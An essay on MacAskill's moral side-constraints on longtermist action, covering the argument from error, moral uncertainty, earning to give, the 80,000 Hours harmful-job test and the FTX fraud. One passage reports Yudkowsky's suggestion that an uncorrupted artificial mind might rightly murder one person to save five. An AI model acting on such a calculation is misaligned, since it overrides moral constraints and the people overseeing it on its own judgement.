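# William MacAskill on moral limits to longtermist action

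## MacAskill's rule against doing harm for the sake of the future

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In August 2022 he published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism, which he defines as the view that changing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". Ben Bramble (2023) objects in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* that this definition is far less modest than it sounds, because longtermists have trillions of years in mind and, on some estimates, as many as 10^54 future people. MacAskill gave a smaller figure in *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll recorded shortly before the book came out. He said that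 future people will outnumber the living by a thousand to one if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species.

MacAskill holds that people who work for the long-term future should keep to commonsense moral constraints, even when a calculation favours breaking them. These are the everyday prohibitions most people accept, such as those on lying, stealing, breaking promises and harming others. He rejects the argument that, because so much depends on the future, a lie or a theft today is justified if it improves the odds that the future goes well.

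### Expected value and side-constraints

The calculation is usually one of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a bookkeeper could take $5,000 from a client's account and is confident that nobody will ever notice. She would give the money to a health programme, where it would have a 50 percent chance of saving two lives and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. If each life counts as 100 points and the client's loss as 5, stealing has an expected value of (0.5 × 200) + (0.5 × 0) − 5 = 95 points, and leaving the money alone has a value of 0.

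If those are her only options and her figures are right, consequentialism implies that she ought to steal. Consequentialism is the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and utilitarianism is the version of it that counts only wellbeing. Most people would say she ought not to steal, and many philosophers would explain why with a side-constraint, a moral rule that limits what one may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

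In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Douglas Portmore (2021) says that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits the act even as a way of preventing two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Under a constraint against theft, the bookkeeper may not steal $5,000 even to stop two other bookkeepers from each stealing $5,000. Someone who treated thefts only as bad outcomes to be minimized would tell her to steal the money. Nozick based the prohibition on the separateness of people. In his view, the client has only her own life to live, and there is no larger being for whom her loss and other people's gain even out. Taking from such a victim for the sake of others, he wrote, "uses him and benefits the others".

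### The rule in MacAskill's words

*What We Owe the Future* limits its own argument by holding that concern for the long term does not entitle anyone to violate other people's rights, and that a person should refuse to do harm even when it seems to lead to the best outcome. MacAskill put the point more strongly on Twitter on August 16, 2022. Bramble reports that he rejected the utilitarian idea that "the ends always justify the means" and endorsed "moral side-constraints (don't violate people's rights!)". That November, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, MacAskill returned to the book's passages in *A personal statement on FTX*.

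Longtermism and the rule are compatible, at least in theory. MacAskill defines longtermism as a claim about which goals deserve priority, and one can accept it while holding that some means are off limits. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* makes the same point about outcomes in general, arguing that the act with the best prospects need not be obligatory, since it may require violating someone's fundamental rights. Even Kieran Setiya, a critic of the book, grants in *The New Moral Mathematics* that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and he describes theirs as a "bounded altruism".

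MacAskill gives two reasons why someone who cares so much about outcomes should still accept this limit. He offered both to Carroll while discussing whether to kill one person to save a hundred. The first is that people make mistakes, which would persuade even a convinced consequentialist. The second is that consequentialism may be false.

### Why people who calculate that harm pays are usually wrong

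MacAskill told Carroll that neither he nor anyone he knew had ever faced a case in which killing one person would do the most good. He said such a case might arise in wartime but comes up mostly in philosophy seminars. He argued that in ordinary life a good consequentialist has reason to be "even more scrupulous" by being very honest, respectful and cooperative.

The rarity of such cases magnifies the effect of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each have an opportunity to do harm for a greater good, and the benefits really would outweigh the harm in 10 of those cases. Suppose also that these people have good judgement and classify nine cases in ten correctly. They will recognise 9 of the 10 genuine cases, but they will also misjudge 99 of the other 990. Of the 108 people who conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm, 99 are wrong, and none of them can tell whether they are among the 99.

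The mistakes can be subtle. The bookkeeper, for example, left out the possibility that the theft would be discovered. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, and the scandal would cost the programme donations that would have saved ten lives, she must subtract another 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, which takes her total from 95 to −5. Acting on the first figure would be naive consequentialism, which means acting on one's own estimate of the consequences without allowing for error, bias, indirect effects or the value of reliable rules.

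This line of thought is much older than effective altruism. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered critics who said that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect general happiness before doing it. Mill replied that people have learned over the whole of human history what effects different kinds of act tend to have. They inherit the results as rules and don't need to work them out again each time, just as sailors don't need to recalculate the nautical almanac at sea. Mill argued, for example, that a convenient lie may do some immediate good but also weakens people's trust in each other's word. Much of human wellbeing depends on that trust, and liars tend to overlook the harm they do to it. Mill accepted exceptions, such as withholding information from a criminal, but he wanted people to recognise them openly and define their limits.

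In Mill's account, a person calculating consequences lacks time and knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described a worse problem in his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Evolution, he argued, favoured people who sincerely believed that they should take power for the good of the tribe and who then used it for themselves. He therefore called human brains "corrupted hardware". If someone concludes that breaking a rule to his own advantage would be best for everybody, his brain would have produced that conclusion whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky defended a ban on certain acts on consequentialist grounds, because people who know they have this bias will get better results by ruling those acts out in advance. In response to a thought experiment in which one murder is certain to save five lives, he said that an artificial mind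 free of such corruption might rightly commit it. He did not extend this answer to himself, because no human being can have the certainty that the example assumes.

The difference between Mill's problem and Yudkowsky's matters in practice because more study will often reduce ignorance, but more thinking may only give a self-serving thinker better excuses. Self-serving bias also pushes estimates mostly one way, whereas ignorance can push them in either direction.

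A consequentialist who accepts these points still has the same goal. *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* compares her to someone shooting at a target who knows that a naive aim is likely to miss and corrects for it. The essay gives the example of murdering one's rivals and harvesting their organs because an initial calculation favors it, and argues that anyone who acted on such calculations would predictably cause disaster.

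How far this protects the bookkeeper's client depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as on how often people err. In the example of the 1,000 occasions, the people who act are wrong eleven times for every time they are right. If each correct judgement did more than eleven times as much good as each mistake did damage, a consequentialist would do better, on the whole, to let everybody act. Longtermists describe stakes large enough to produce such a ratio. But people's judgement is weakest about the far future. Bramble notes that most longtermists accept that people are still poor at predicting the very long-term effects of policies. MacAskill told Carroll that aviation became safe because engineers could study many crashes, whereas nobody gets that kind of feedback on disasters that come once in a century. Somebody who justifies a theft by its effects a thousand years from now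 will never learn whether the prediction was right.

Even if the argument from error works, it also protects the client only because stealing from her would probably turn out badly overall. If the bookkeeper's figures were correct, she would have no grounds for complaint under this argument.

### Why rights deserve weight even if utilitarianism is plausible

Many people reject utilitarianism because it appears to permit outrageous violations of rights in hypothetical cases. The textbook chapter *The rights objection* (2023), which MacAskill wrote with Darius Meissner and Richard Yetter Chappell, explores how utilitarians might best respond. MacAskill's own rule has another justification, which does not require him to settle whether the objection succeeds.

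MacAskill supports the rule by appealing to moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true rather than about the facts. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how to act under moral uncertainty, and later a book, *Moral Uncertainty*, with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Suppose a bookkeeper is considering stealing money for a programme that might save two lives. Whether the programme will save anyone is a factual question. She is morally uncertain if she wonders whether saving two lives could justify theft at all, which evidence about the programme wouldn't settle.

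MacAskill told Carroll that people should have some degree of belief in several moral theories and act on the best compromise between them. On some plausible theories, people have rights against being used as a means, even for the greater good, and violating those rights is very serious. So he thinks the best compromise is to promote the good without violating anyone's rights. *Moral uncertainty*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, likewise concludes that people who find consequentialism the most plausible theory should still avoid serious violations of rights.

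The rule is appealing partly because following it usually sacrifices little. A consequentialist bookkeeper who doesn't steal her client's money can still donate her own or persuade the client to donate. If she does steal and rights are real, she has committed a grave wrong that no later donation can undo.

This reasoning is weaker than MacAskill's August 2022 tweet makes it sound. The tweet endorses side-constraints outright, but in the interview with Carroll he reaches them by compromise. He also says there that, "at least in the seminar room", he finds the arguments for utilitarianism over other forms of consequentialism quite compelling. A person can keep the rule on those terms while thinking that rights probably have no fundamental importance. The difference between believing in constraints and hedging in case they exist is partly verbal, but someone who is only hedging has reason to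 keep the rule only while it doesn't require giving up too much good.

Weighing moral theories in this way can also support longtermist action. 80,000 Hours advises consequentialists to respect rights, and for the same reason it advises non-consequentialists to put more effort into doing enormous amounts of good. It adds that someone who gives even some weight to the view that extra happy lives make the world better should act as if longtermism were correct. The bookkeeper's decision must therefore take account of the vast future as well as rights, and the outcome depends on how strongly each theory favours an act and how much credence one has in it. MacAskill had himself warned against quick conclusions of this kind. His 2019 paper *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* argues that philosophers have drawn the practical implications too simplistically, partly because separate moral questions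 interact. For instance, a person's view about the value of future lives changes how much she thinks she gives up by keeping a promise today.

### Which acts the rule covers, and whether it is absolute

"Do no harm" must prohibit only some ways of causing harm, such as violating rights or using people as means, because a ban on causing any harm at all would forbid nearly everything. Even a drive to the shops slightly alters other people's movements, and over centuries it will change who meets whom, who is born, and who suffers what. In his brief statements of the rule, MacAskill mentions both rights and harm without saying where the line between them runs. He leaves it unclear, for example, what the rule implies for someone who takes a small part in a harm that others would carry out anyway.

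MacAskill's rule against doing harm does not cover failing to help. Bramble objects that if longtermists knew how to make the distant future far more populous and happy, they could accept the rule and still let people today go without decent healthcare, education or food. He considers longtermism radical because of this possibility, which the rule does not remove.

Future people also complicate the rule's scope, since someone might try to justify harming a person now as a defence of future people's rights. Giacomo Floris (2026) argues that distant future people have some rights at present, as "expected persons", but that these are less stringent than the rights of people already alive. Portmore's definition also weighs against this justification. A constraint holds even when violating it would prevent a greater number of comparable violations, so future rights would not by themselves create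 an exception.

MacAskill's wording does not make the rule absolute, either, because denying that the ends *always* justify the means leaves open that they sometimes do. This is compatible with moderate deontology, the view that constraints forbid harm even for a better outcome, unless enough is at stake. Portmore gives a precise example of such a view. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 lives. The threshold can then fall in proportion to the risk, so that someone who takes a probability *n* of killing an innocent person must save at least *n* × 1,000 lives. He imagines a wheel that, if spun, is certain to save 499 people and has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. Spinning it is wrong because it would have to save at least 0.5 × 1,000, or 500, people.

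Portmore notes that Nozick avoided the question of whether side-constraints still hold in a catastrophe. A longtermist has more trouble avoiding it. A rule that permits harm only when it saves at least 1,000 lives will rarely permit it in a hospital or a bank. But if those lives can include billions of future ones, almost any claim to have made the future safer will meet the threshold.

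## Taking a harmful job in order to donate

MacAskill first wrote at length about harmful means in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a paper published online in June 2013 and in print the following year. In it, he defends what effective altruists call earning to give (choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income) and extends the defence to some jobs that hurt people.

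### The replaceability argument

The paper's main example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or she can take a job that pays $150,000, donate two thirds of it and live on the same $50,000. Charity jobs attract many good applicants, so if Sophie turns hers down, somebody else will do it. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, taking the charity job saves only one extra life a week. Most of the money she would donate from the lucrative job would not be given otherwise, because whoever took that job in her place would probably give away very little.

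MacAskill argued that Sophie's donations could pay for two charity workers, and that she could choose a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that offered her a job. If half the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway, she does 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good by donating as by working for the charity. He called these figures conservative.

If Sophie declines a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before. MacAskill argued that nobody is therefore worse off if Sophie takes the job, while the people who receive her donations are better off. He wrote that the world's poorest people would all ask her to take it if they understood the situation. He compared her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one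 person who would have died anyway. Williams used the story to criticise utilitarianism, but he thought that Jim should probably kill the one person.

Financial speculation is a harder case. Suppose Sophie trades wheat in a way that makes prices more volatile, which hurts poor people. Her replacement would have made different trades and hurt different people, so some of her victims are worse off because of her. MacAskill answered that she doesn't intend the harm, which is a side effect of earning money to give away. If she does less damage than her replacement would have done, her choice resembles diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much damage or more, it resembles bombing an ammunition factory knowing that some civilians will die. He thought the benefit must then be much larger than the harm, so it would not be right to kill 100 civilians as a side effect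 of saving 101.

This defence covers the wheat trader, who would be just as happy to make her money without hurting anyone, but not a swindler, since the money he donates is the money his victims lose.

MacAskill concluded that donating from a "morally controversial" career is often ethically preferable to donating from a less lucrative but innocuous one. He called a career morally controversial if there is typically a strong non-consequentialist reason against it, and gave petrochemicals, the arms industry and parts of finance as examples. He meant preferable only with respect to a person's altruistic reasons, not to what she is obliged to do or should do all things considered. He did not extend the conclusion to careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing, drug dealing or child trafficking. He wrote that the moral reasons against those are much stronger, and that a donor who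 took one would risk discrediting earning to give. In a blog post that June, MacAskill (2013) defended corporate law against the objection that it benefits big business while making the poor worse off.

80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post about investment banking, acknowledged a well-known difficulty with replaceability. If everyone assumes that somebody else will do the harmful work, it gets done even when they would all be happier agreeing to refuse it. The post also conceded that replaceability reduces the harm a banker does without eliminating it. The organisation later gave the argument less weight, as the title of its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) indicates. Anyone using replaceability to show that a job makes little difference would now need a much more detailed analysis.

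### Why harmful jobs are usually a mistake

MacAskill returned to the subject in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an 80,000 Hours article written with Benjamin Todd, one of the organization's co-founders. The organization dates the article to June 2017 and its latest update to March 2023. MacAskill and Todd conclude that "in the vast majority of cases" it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the overall benefits seem greater than the harms.

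MacAskill and Todd don't tell readers to avoid all harm, since even a doctor will eventually make a mistake that kills someone. They think it matters how much harm a job does and how the harm comes about. An overpaid banker may be a waste of society's money, but they consider that very different from a banker who commits fraud, which is their example of impermissible harm.

Two of their five reasons, people's rights and moral uncertainty, also appear in MacAskill's general case for the rule. To support the point about moral uncertainty, 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers, of whom only 23.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. MacAskill and Todd also make the practical point that people who find someone's work unethical will not want to cooperate with that person later.

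The other reasons would apply even if consequentialism were certainly true. Harmful jobs have drawbacks that are easy to miss. They can damage the reputation of the worker and of any movement he belongs to, and working with unethical colleagues can gradually change his character. He may burn out, or find that his skills lose their value when regulators shrink the industry. He also makes such jobs more respectable for people who don't intend to donate.

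Estimates of the benefits tend to be too high. Someone who roughly estimates the benefits of twenty jobs and picks the one that looks best will often pick one they overrated, an effect known as regression to the mean. Overconfidence makes this worse. MacAskill and Todd note that many of the worst people in history believed they were doing harm for the greater good.

Their last reason is that there is usually a similar job that does less harm. Somebody who wants a high income from finance can go into venture capital instead of selling misleading financial products.

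### Whether MacAskill changed his mind

The paper and the article are compatible in principle. Both allow harm as a side effect of a much greater good, and neither defends fraud. A morally controversial job need not be seriously harmful, so it could be true that controversial jobs are often worth taking even if seriously harmful ones almost never are. According to the 80,000 Hours article, much of finance would be controversial but not seriously harmful.

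MacAskill's 2013 argument and the later article give conflicting career advice. His 2013 argument for taking morally controversial jobs in order to donate covered the arms industry, whereas the later article lists weapons development among jobs that probably do too much harm even if the worker donates. It says that oil and gas, the industry of Sophie the engineer, might belong on that list too. In 2013 MacAskill thought that the risks of burnout and corruption did not undermine the core of his argument, and he suggested that a donor could protect herself by announcing her plans publicly or signing a legally binding deed to give. The later article treats similar risks as reasons not to take the job.

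His treatment of Oskar Schindler changed as well. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. In 2013 MacAskill used him to support a general claim, challenging critics to explain why Schindler acted well if working for an immoral organisation is always wrong. The article with Todd presents Schindler as an exception, an example of what a person may do in an emergency.

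Most of this shift came before the collapse of FTX. Giving Compass, a site for donors, reproduces an earlier summary of the article that already contains the "vast majority" conclusion. That summary lacks the current version's advice to avoid actions within a job that seem very wrong by commonsense standards. The current version also explicitly rules out committing fraud or stealing while earning to give, and it mentions the charges against Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, so that passage must have been written after the collapse.

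### The test applied to two jobs

80,000 Hours offers a procedure for difficult cases. If the harms of a job, including hidden ones, exceed the benefits, one should not take it. If one can be highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, the benefits plausibly outweigh any other moral objection. MacAskill and Todd describe the figure of 100 as a rough impression of what many people think, and say it might be 10 for someone with more consequentialist views and over 1,000 for someone with more deontological ones. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, there is probably a reason to refuse if the job uses harm to others as a means, if the people who lose out have not consented, or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

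They apply this to a financier who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. Using charity evaluations from 2016, they estimate that each dollar donated does as much good as giving $80 to randomly chosen Americans. The donation is then equivalent to giving Americans $4 million a year, and saves about seven lives. They estimate that an average finance worker does between $42,000 and about $70,000 of harm, so the benefits are more than 50 times as large. They warn that the figures are very uncertain, and that many of the executives who oversaw reckless lending before the 2008 crisis probably did more damage than their donations could have offset.

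Suppose a hedge fund trader and a mortgage seller both earn that salary and make that donation, and each costs other people $100,000 a year. The benefits are 40 times the harms in both cases, so whether each may take the job depends on the further questions. The trader may take his job because his profits come from investors who understand the risks and choose to trade, which MacAskill and Todd compare to winning money from a friend at poker. The seller may not take hers because she makes her sales by hiding from customers that a small rise in interest rates would make their loans unaffordable. This deceives them, and they cannot consent to a risk they don't know about.

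Replaceability complicates the seller's case. Suppose that if she turned the job down, her replacement would cost borrowers $90,000 a year and donate nothing. She then adds only $10,000 of harm, and the benefits are 400 times as large. That is above the threshold of 100, so the questions about deception and consent would never come up. The procedure calls for the "counterfactual" benefits but does not specify whether to subtract the harm that a replacement would do. Under a side-constraint, the full $100,000 counts, because she is prohibited from deceiving her customers even if a colleague would otherwise deceive them.

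The seller has also compared her donation with giving nothing, when she should compare it with what she could give from an honest job. If an honest lender would pay her $190,000, she could keep the same $150,000 to live on and donate $40,000. The dishonest job then brings in only $10,000 more for charity, which is worth $800,000 on the same scale.

| What the dishonest job adds in donations | Benefit ÷ all the harm she does ($100,000) | Benefit ÷ the harm she adds ($10,000) |
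|---|---|---|
| $50,000, if she would otherwise give nothing | 40 | 400 |
| $10,000, if she would otherwise take the honest job | 8 | 80 |

The deception rules out the job in three of the four calculations, because their results are below 100. The job passes only when the calculation subtracts her replacement's harm and ignores the honest job. If a reader set the threshold at 10, however, the job would pass in every case but one. Under the ban on fraud in the current version of the article, the answer is the same whichever calculation she uses.

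### Whether a billionaire is the exception

MacAskill and Todd do not treat rights as absolute, and they write that almost all ethicists would agree. They also write that most people would think it right to kill one person if that were the only way to save 100,000. They reserve such violations for exceptional circumstances.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the journalist Eric Levitz argued in New York magazine that Bankman-Fried could reasonably have thought his circumstances exceptional (quoted in The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*). Levitz accepted that MacAskill and Todd had used fraud as their standard example of what not to do. But he argued that very few members of an altruistic movement ever acquire a $16 billion fortune and free its organisations from worrying about money. He asked why, if killing one person to save 100,000 is permissible,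 it would be wrong to scam crypto investors in order to feed the poor or prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. 80,000 Hours, which published MacAskill and Todd's article, had also presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of earning to give, which it later called a mistake (80,000 Hours, 2023).

The article contains a fairly good reply. MacAskill and Todd set its thresholds by assuming that the sizes of the benefits and harms are certain. They never are, so the two recommend significantly more caution in practice. They say anyone who would personally gain money, influence or status from the harm should be especially cautious, and a billionaire who keeps his company alive by fraud gains all three. They generally advise people to "stick to simple rules" and not do anything that seems seriously wrong.

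Wealth does not help the billionaire pass the test either, because the test depends on the ratio of good to harm. By the article's figures, taking a dollar from a random American and giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good as harm, before counting hidden harms. That ratio is the same whether the thief takes $5,000 or $5 billion. The theft fails the test because the ratio is below 100 and the victims have not consented. By contrast, killing one person to save 100,000 has a ratio of 100,000 to 1.

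His case would be stronger if he believed that protecting the long-term future does 100 times as much good per dollar as preventing malaria. His ratio would rise from 80 to 8,000, above even the strictest of the suggested thresholds. Only the warnings about overconfidence and personal gain would then count against taking the job, and he would have to apply them to himself.

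## The FTX fraud and MacAskill's response

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. In a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill recalls that they discussed earning to give over lunch before one of his talks on careers. Bankman-Fried told him that his parents, both Stanford law professors, had raised him as a consequentialist. Bankman-Fried was already active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. Six months later he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street.

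Bankman-Fried later founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade for themselves. In early 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser to the Future Fund, the branch of FTX's foundation that made grants to reduce existential risks. These are disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

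FTX assured customers that their deposits were safe, but Bankman-Fried was moving billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet led customers to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

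Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Alameda head Caroline Ellison and FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. He asked the Supreme Court to review it that September (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*), and no ruling had been reported by early December. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon (The Straits Times, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026).

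In his appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge should have let him present evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would have got their money back in time. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's answer that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he might return it. The law of fraud works like a side-constraint because it prohibits getting money by deception even when the expected outcome is good.

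### The statement of November 2022

MacAskill responded within about a day of the bankruptcy, in a Twitter thread that he reposted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He did not yet know exactly what had happened, but he thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. He promised to apologise if new information cleared them. He therefore made his condemnation conditional, writing that if those involved had deceived people and committed fraud, whether or not it was illegal, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community".

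The rule he stated had no such condition. He wrote that the wish to make the world better "in no way justifies fraud", and added: "If you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." His tweet that August had left room for exceptions, but in November he allowed none, at least for fraud. He gave no new argument for the stricter position and said he hoped to write more soon. He took almost a year and a half to do so, partly because lawyers advised him not to speak and partly because a charity whose board he sat on had commissioned an investigation.

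In the statement, MacAskill also wrote that the EA community had for years emphasised integrity, honesty and respect for commonsense moral constraints. If Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he "did not listen" and must have thought himself above such considerations. But MacAskill admitted that he had regarded warnings about the misuse of EA ideas as speculative and unlikely to come true, and that he was probably wrong.

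The claim and the admission support different conclusions. If Bankman-Fried simply abandoned the movement's principles, his crimes are poor evidence that those principles are dangerous. But if he was misusing its ideas, years of emphasis on integrity had not been enough to prevent it.

### What effective altruists had written about honesty

MacAskill supported his claim with passages from *What We Owe the Future* and three other documents. One was *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism. Ord warns that when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, some people will feel justified in doing whatever it takes. He tells readers never to give in to that temptation, because one person acting without integrity "could stain the whole cause".

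Another was the set of guiding principles that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, published in 2017. These commit the Centre to being honest and trustworthy, on the grounds that trust, cooperation and accurate information are essential to doing good.

The last was an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published two months before FTX collapsed. Karnofsky argued that people who maximise one thing tend to sacrifice everything else, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, and Karnofsky thought none of them really knew what that was. He believed that most of them were moderate in practice, but that they would have to keep working to stay moderate because the movement's core ideas encouraged the opposite.

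These documents show that the tradition MacAskill cited existed before FTX collapsed. They give less support to the idea that the movement taught people to respect moral constraints for their own sake. Ord and the Centre mostly appeal to the consequences of dishonesty, such as lost trust and a damaged reputation. Someone confident of not being caught could conclude that these warnings do not apply to him. Karnofsky's essay supports MacAskill's critics at least as much as it supports him, because it locates the danger in the movement's central idea.

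MacAskill's own remarks about Bankman-Fried before the collapse, compiled by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, had a different emphasis. In 2022 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Bankman-Fried had given FTX a 20 percent chance of success when he started it. MacAskill thought founding it was still the better choice in expectation, because Bankman-Fried could make far more from it than he would earn at Jane Street. He argued that altruists should generally take more risks than people who are earning for themselves. An extra $100,000 makes little difference to the life of someone who already earns a million, but it does about as much good as any other $100,000 if they give it away.

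Founding a company that will probably fail isn't dishonest, but MacAskill was using FTX to teach ambition, and the biggest disagreement he could name with Bankman-Fried was that Bankman-Fried was more gung-ho. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), a set of posts on the EA Forum, MacAskill concedes that he used to treat the confusion of EA with naive utilitarianism as a misunderstanding, and his reply to it as "an afterthought". That seems a fairer description of the record than his 2022 statement, because the warnings existed but were not what newcomers heard first.

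### Evidence that the reasoning contributed

Ellison gave the most direct evidence when she testified in October 2023. She said Bankman-Fried described himself as a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing within utilitarianism didn't work. She testified that, in his view, the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. She said working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal over time. In June 2022, when a lender asked for Alameda's balance sheet, she prepared seven versions and sent one that concealed how much the firm had borrowed from FTX's customers.

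This testimony bears on MacAskill's rule because the attempts that Bankman-Fried reportedly dismissed include the argument from error, the reason MacAskill expects even a convinced consequentialist to accept. Ellison had an incentive to blame her former boss, since she was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a shorter sentence. But she also incriminated herself, and her account of his views fits what he said in public.

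In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described a game to Bankman-Fried on his podcast, with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. After some caveats about the hypothetical, Bankman-Fried defended doing so. When Cowen suggested that he would almost certainly end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

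Suppose a man makes the same bet with money, staking his entire fortune on each round. On average, a round multiplies his wealth by (0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02, so his expected wealth after ten rounds is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times what he started with. But he has money left only if he wins all ten rounds. The chance of that is 0.51^10, or about 0.12 percent, and it would leave him with 1,024 times his original fortune. The other 99.88 percent of the time, he loses everything. Someone who cares only about expected wealth would still play an eleventh round.

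Accepting such a gamble is different from violating anyone's rights. A man who gambles his own money may be foolish but wrongs nobody, while one who steals his neighbour's savings and puts them in government bonds wrongs his neighbour despite taking very little risk. Cowen's version of the gamble is more troubling than the one with money because the player stakes everyone else's lives without asking them. FTX's customers were in a similar position, since they had not agreed to fund Alameda's trades. A taste for risk may explain how Alameda came to need billions of dollars, but it doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried thought he could take the money from customers, as Ellison's testimony about lying and stealing does.

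Some critics inside the movement draw a broader conclusion. One commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* argues that a group made up mostly of effective altruists committed the fraud, motivated to some degree by EA-style reasoning. The commenter adds that effective altruists make up about one millionth of the world's population but have committed more than 10 percent of the largest financial frauds in history. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on a single case, and people are only making it because that case involved effective altruists.

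Critics can make a better argument from Karnofsky's essay without any statistics. A movement that teaches ambitious young people to judge their actions by results, and tells them that enormous amounts of good depend on their choices, gives them a standing reason to break rules. If it then relies on prudence to restrain them, it will eventually meet somebody who trusts his own judgement more than the warnings. MacAskill is also badly placed to deny that the movement influenced Bankman-Fried, whose giving he described before the collapse as "in significant part on the basis of meeting me". If he could take some credit for the donations, critics may fairly ask how much of the blame he shares.

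Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill, so effective altruism was not where he learned the moral theory that Ellison described. He did get a career plan, some of his early colleagues and a good deal of admiration from the movement.

### MacAskill's doubts that anyone calculated

MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that after FTX collapsed, he had worried the trial would turn up a spreadsheet with a title like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". As he learned more, he came to think the fraud had not been carefully planned. It looked to him like a terrible bet by any standard, selfish or altruistic.

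He also drew on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School. According to MacAskill, Soltes rejects the ideas that a few bad people commit most such crimes and that offenders weigh the pros and cons. Many never think of what they are doing as fraud. Their victims are far away, the harm comes later, and all they see is numbers on a screen, so they don't have the feelings that would stop them from hitting someone. Often nobody around them objects. Soltes gives the example of the investor Ben Horowitz, who nearly adopted a payment scheme similar to ones that sent other people to prison, but consulted a good lawyer who told him not to.

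Some of the trial evidence fits this account. Wang testified that in 2019 Bankman-Fried had FTX's code changed so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited. The limit on what it could borrow eventually reached $65 billion. If Soltes is right, one would expect a privilege like this to grow for years without anyone objecting. The concealment is harder to explain as thoughtlessness. Neumeister reports that, according to the appeals court, Bankman-Fried falsified business records to hide the transfers while publicly telling customers that their money was safe. Producing seven balance sheets also takes deliberate thought. At the sentencing, Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

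MacAskill's point about the terrible bet doesn't settle much. Naive consequentialists also make bad estimates, so a disaster is about as likely to follow from a naive calculation as from none. And a man who would keep playing Cowen's game would accept a very high chance of disaster.

MacAskill also found a Facebook exchange from before FTX existed. Someone had shared Yudkowsky's essay on why people should keep to moral rules, and Bankman-Fried commented that its point was obvious. So he knew the argument and at one time accepted it. MacAskill allows that Bankman-Fried may have changed his mind, and if Ellison's testimony is accurate, he did. His public statements are weak evidence of his views, because a few days after the bankruptcy he told the journalist Kelsey Piper in private messages that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, although he later said he had meant the things companies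 do to look good.

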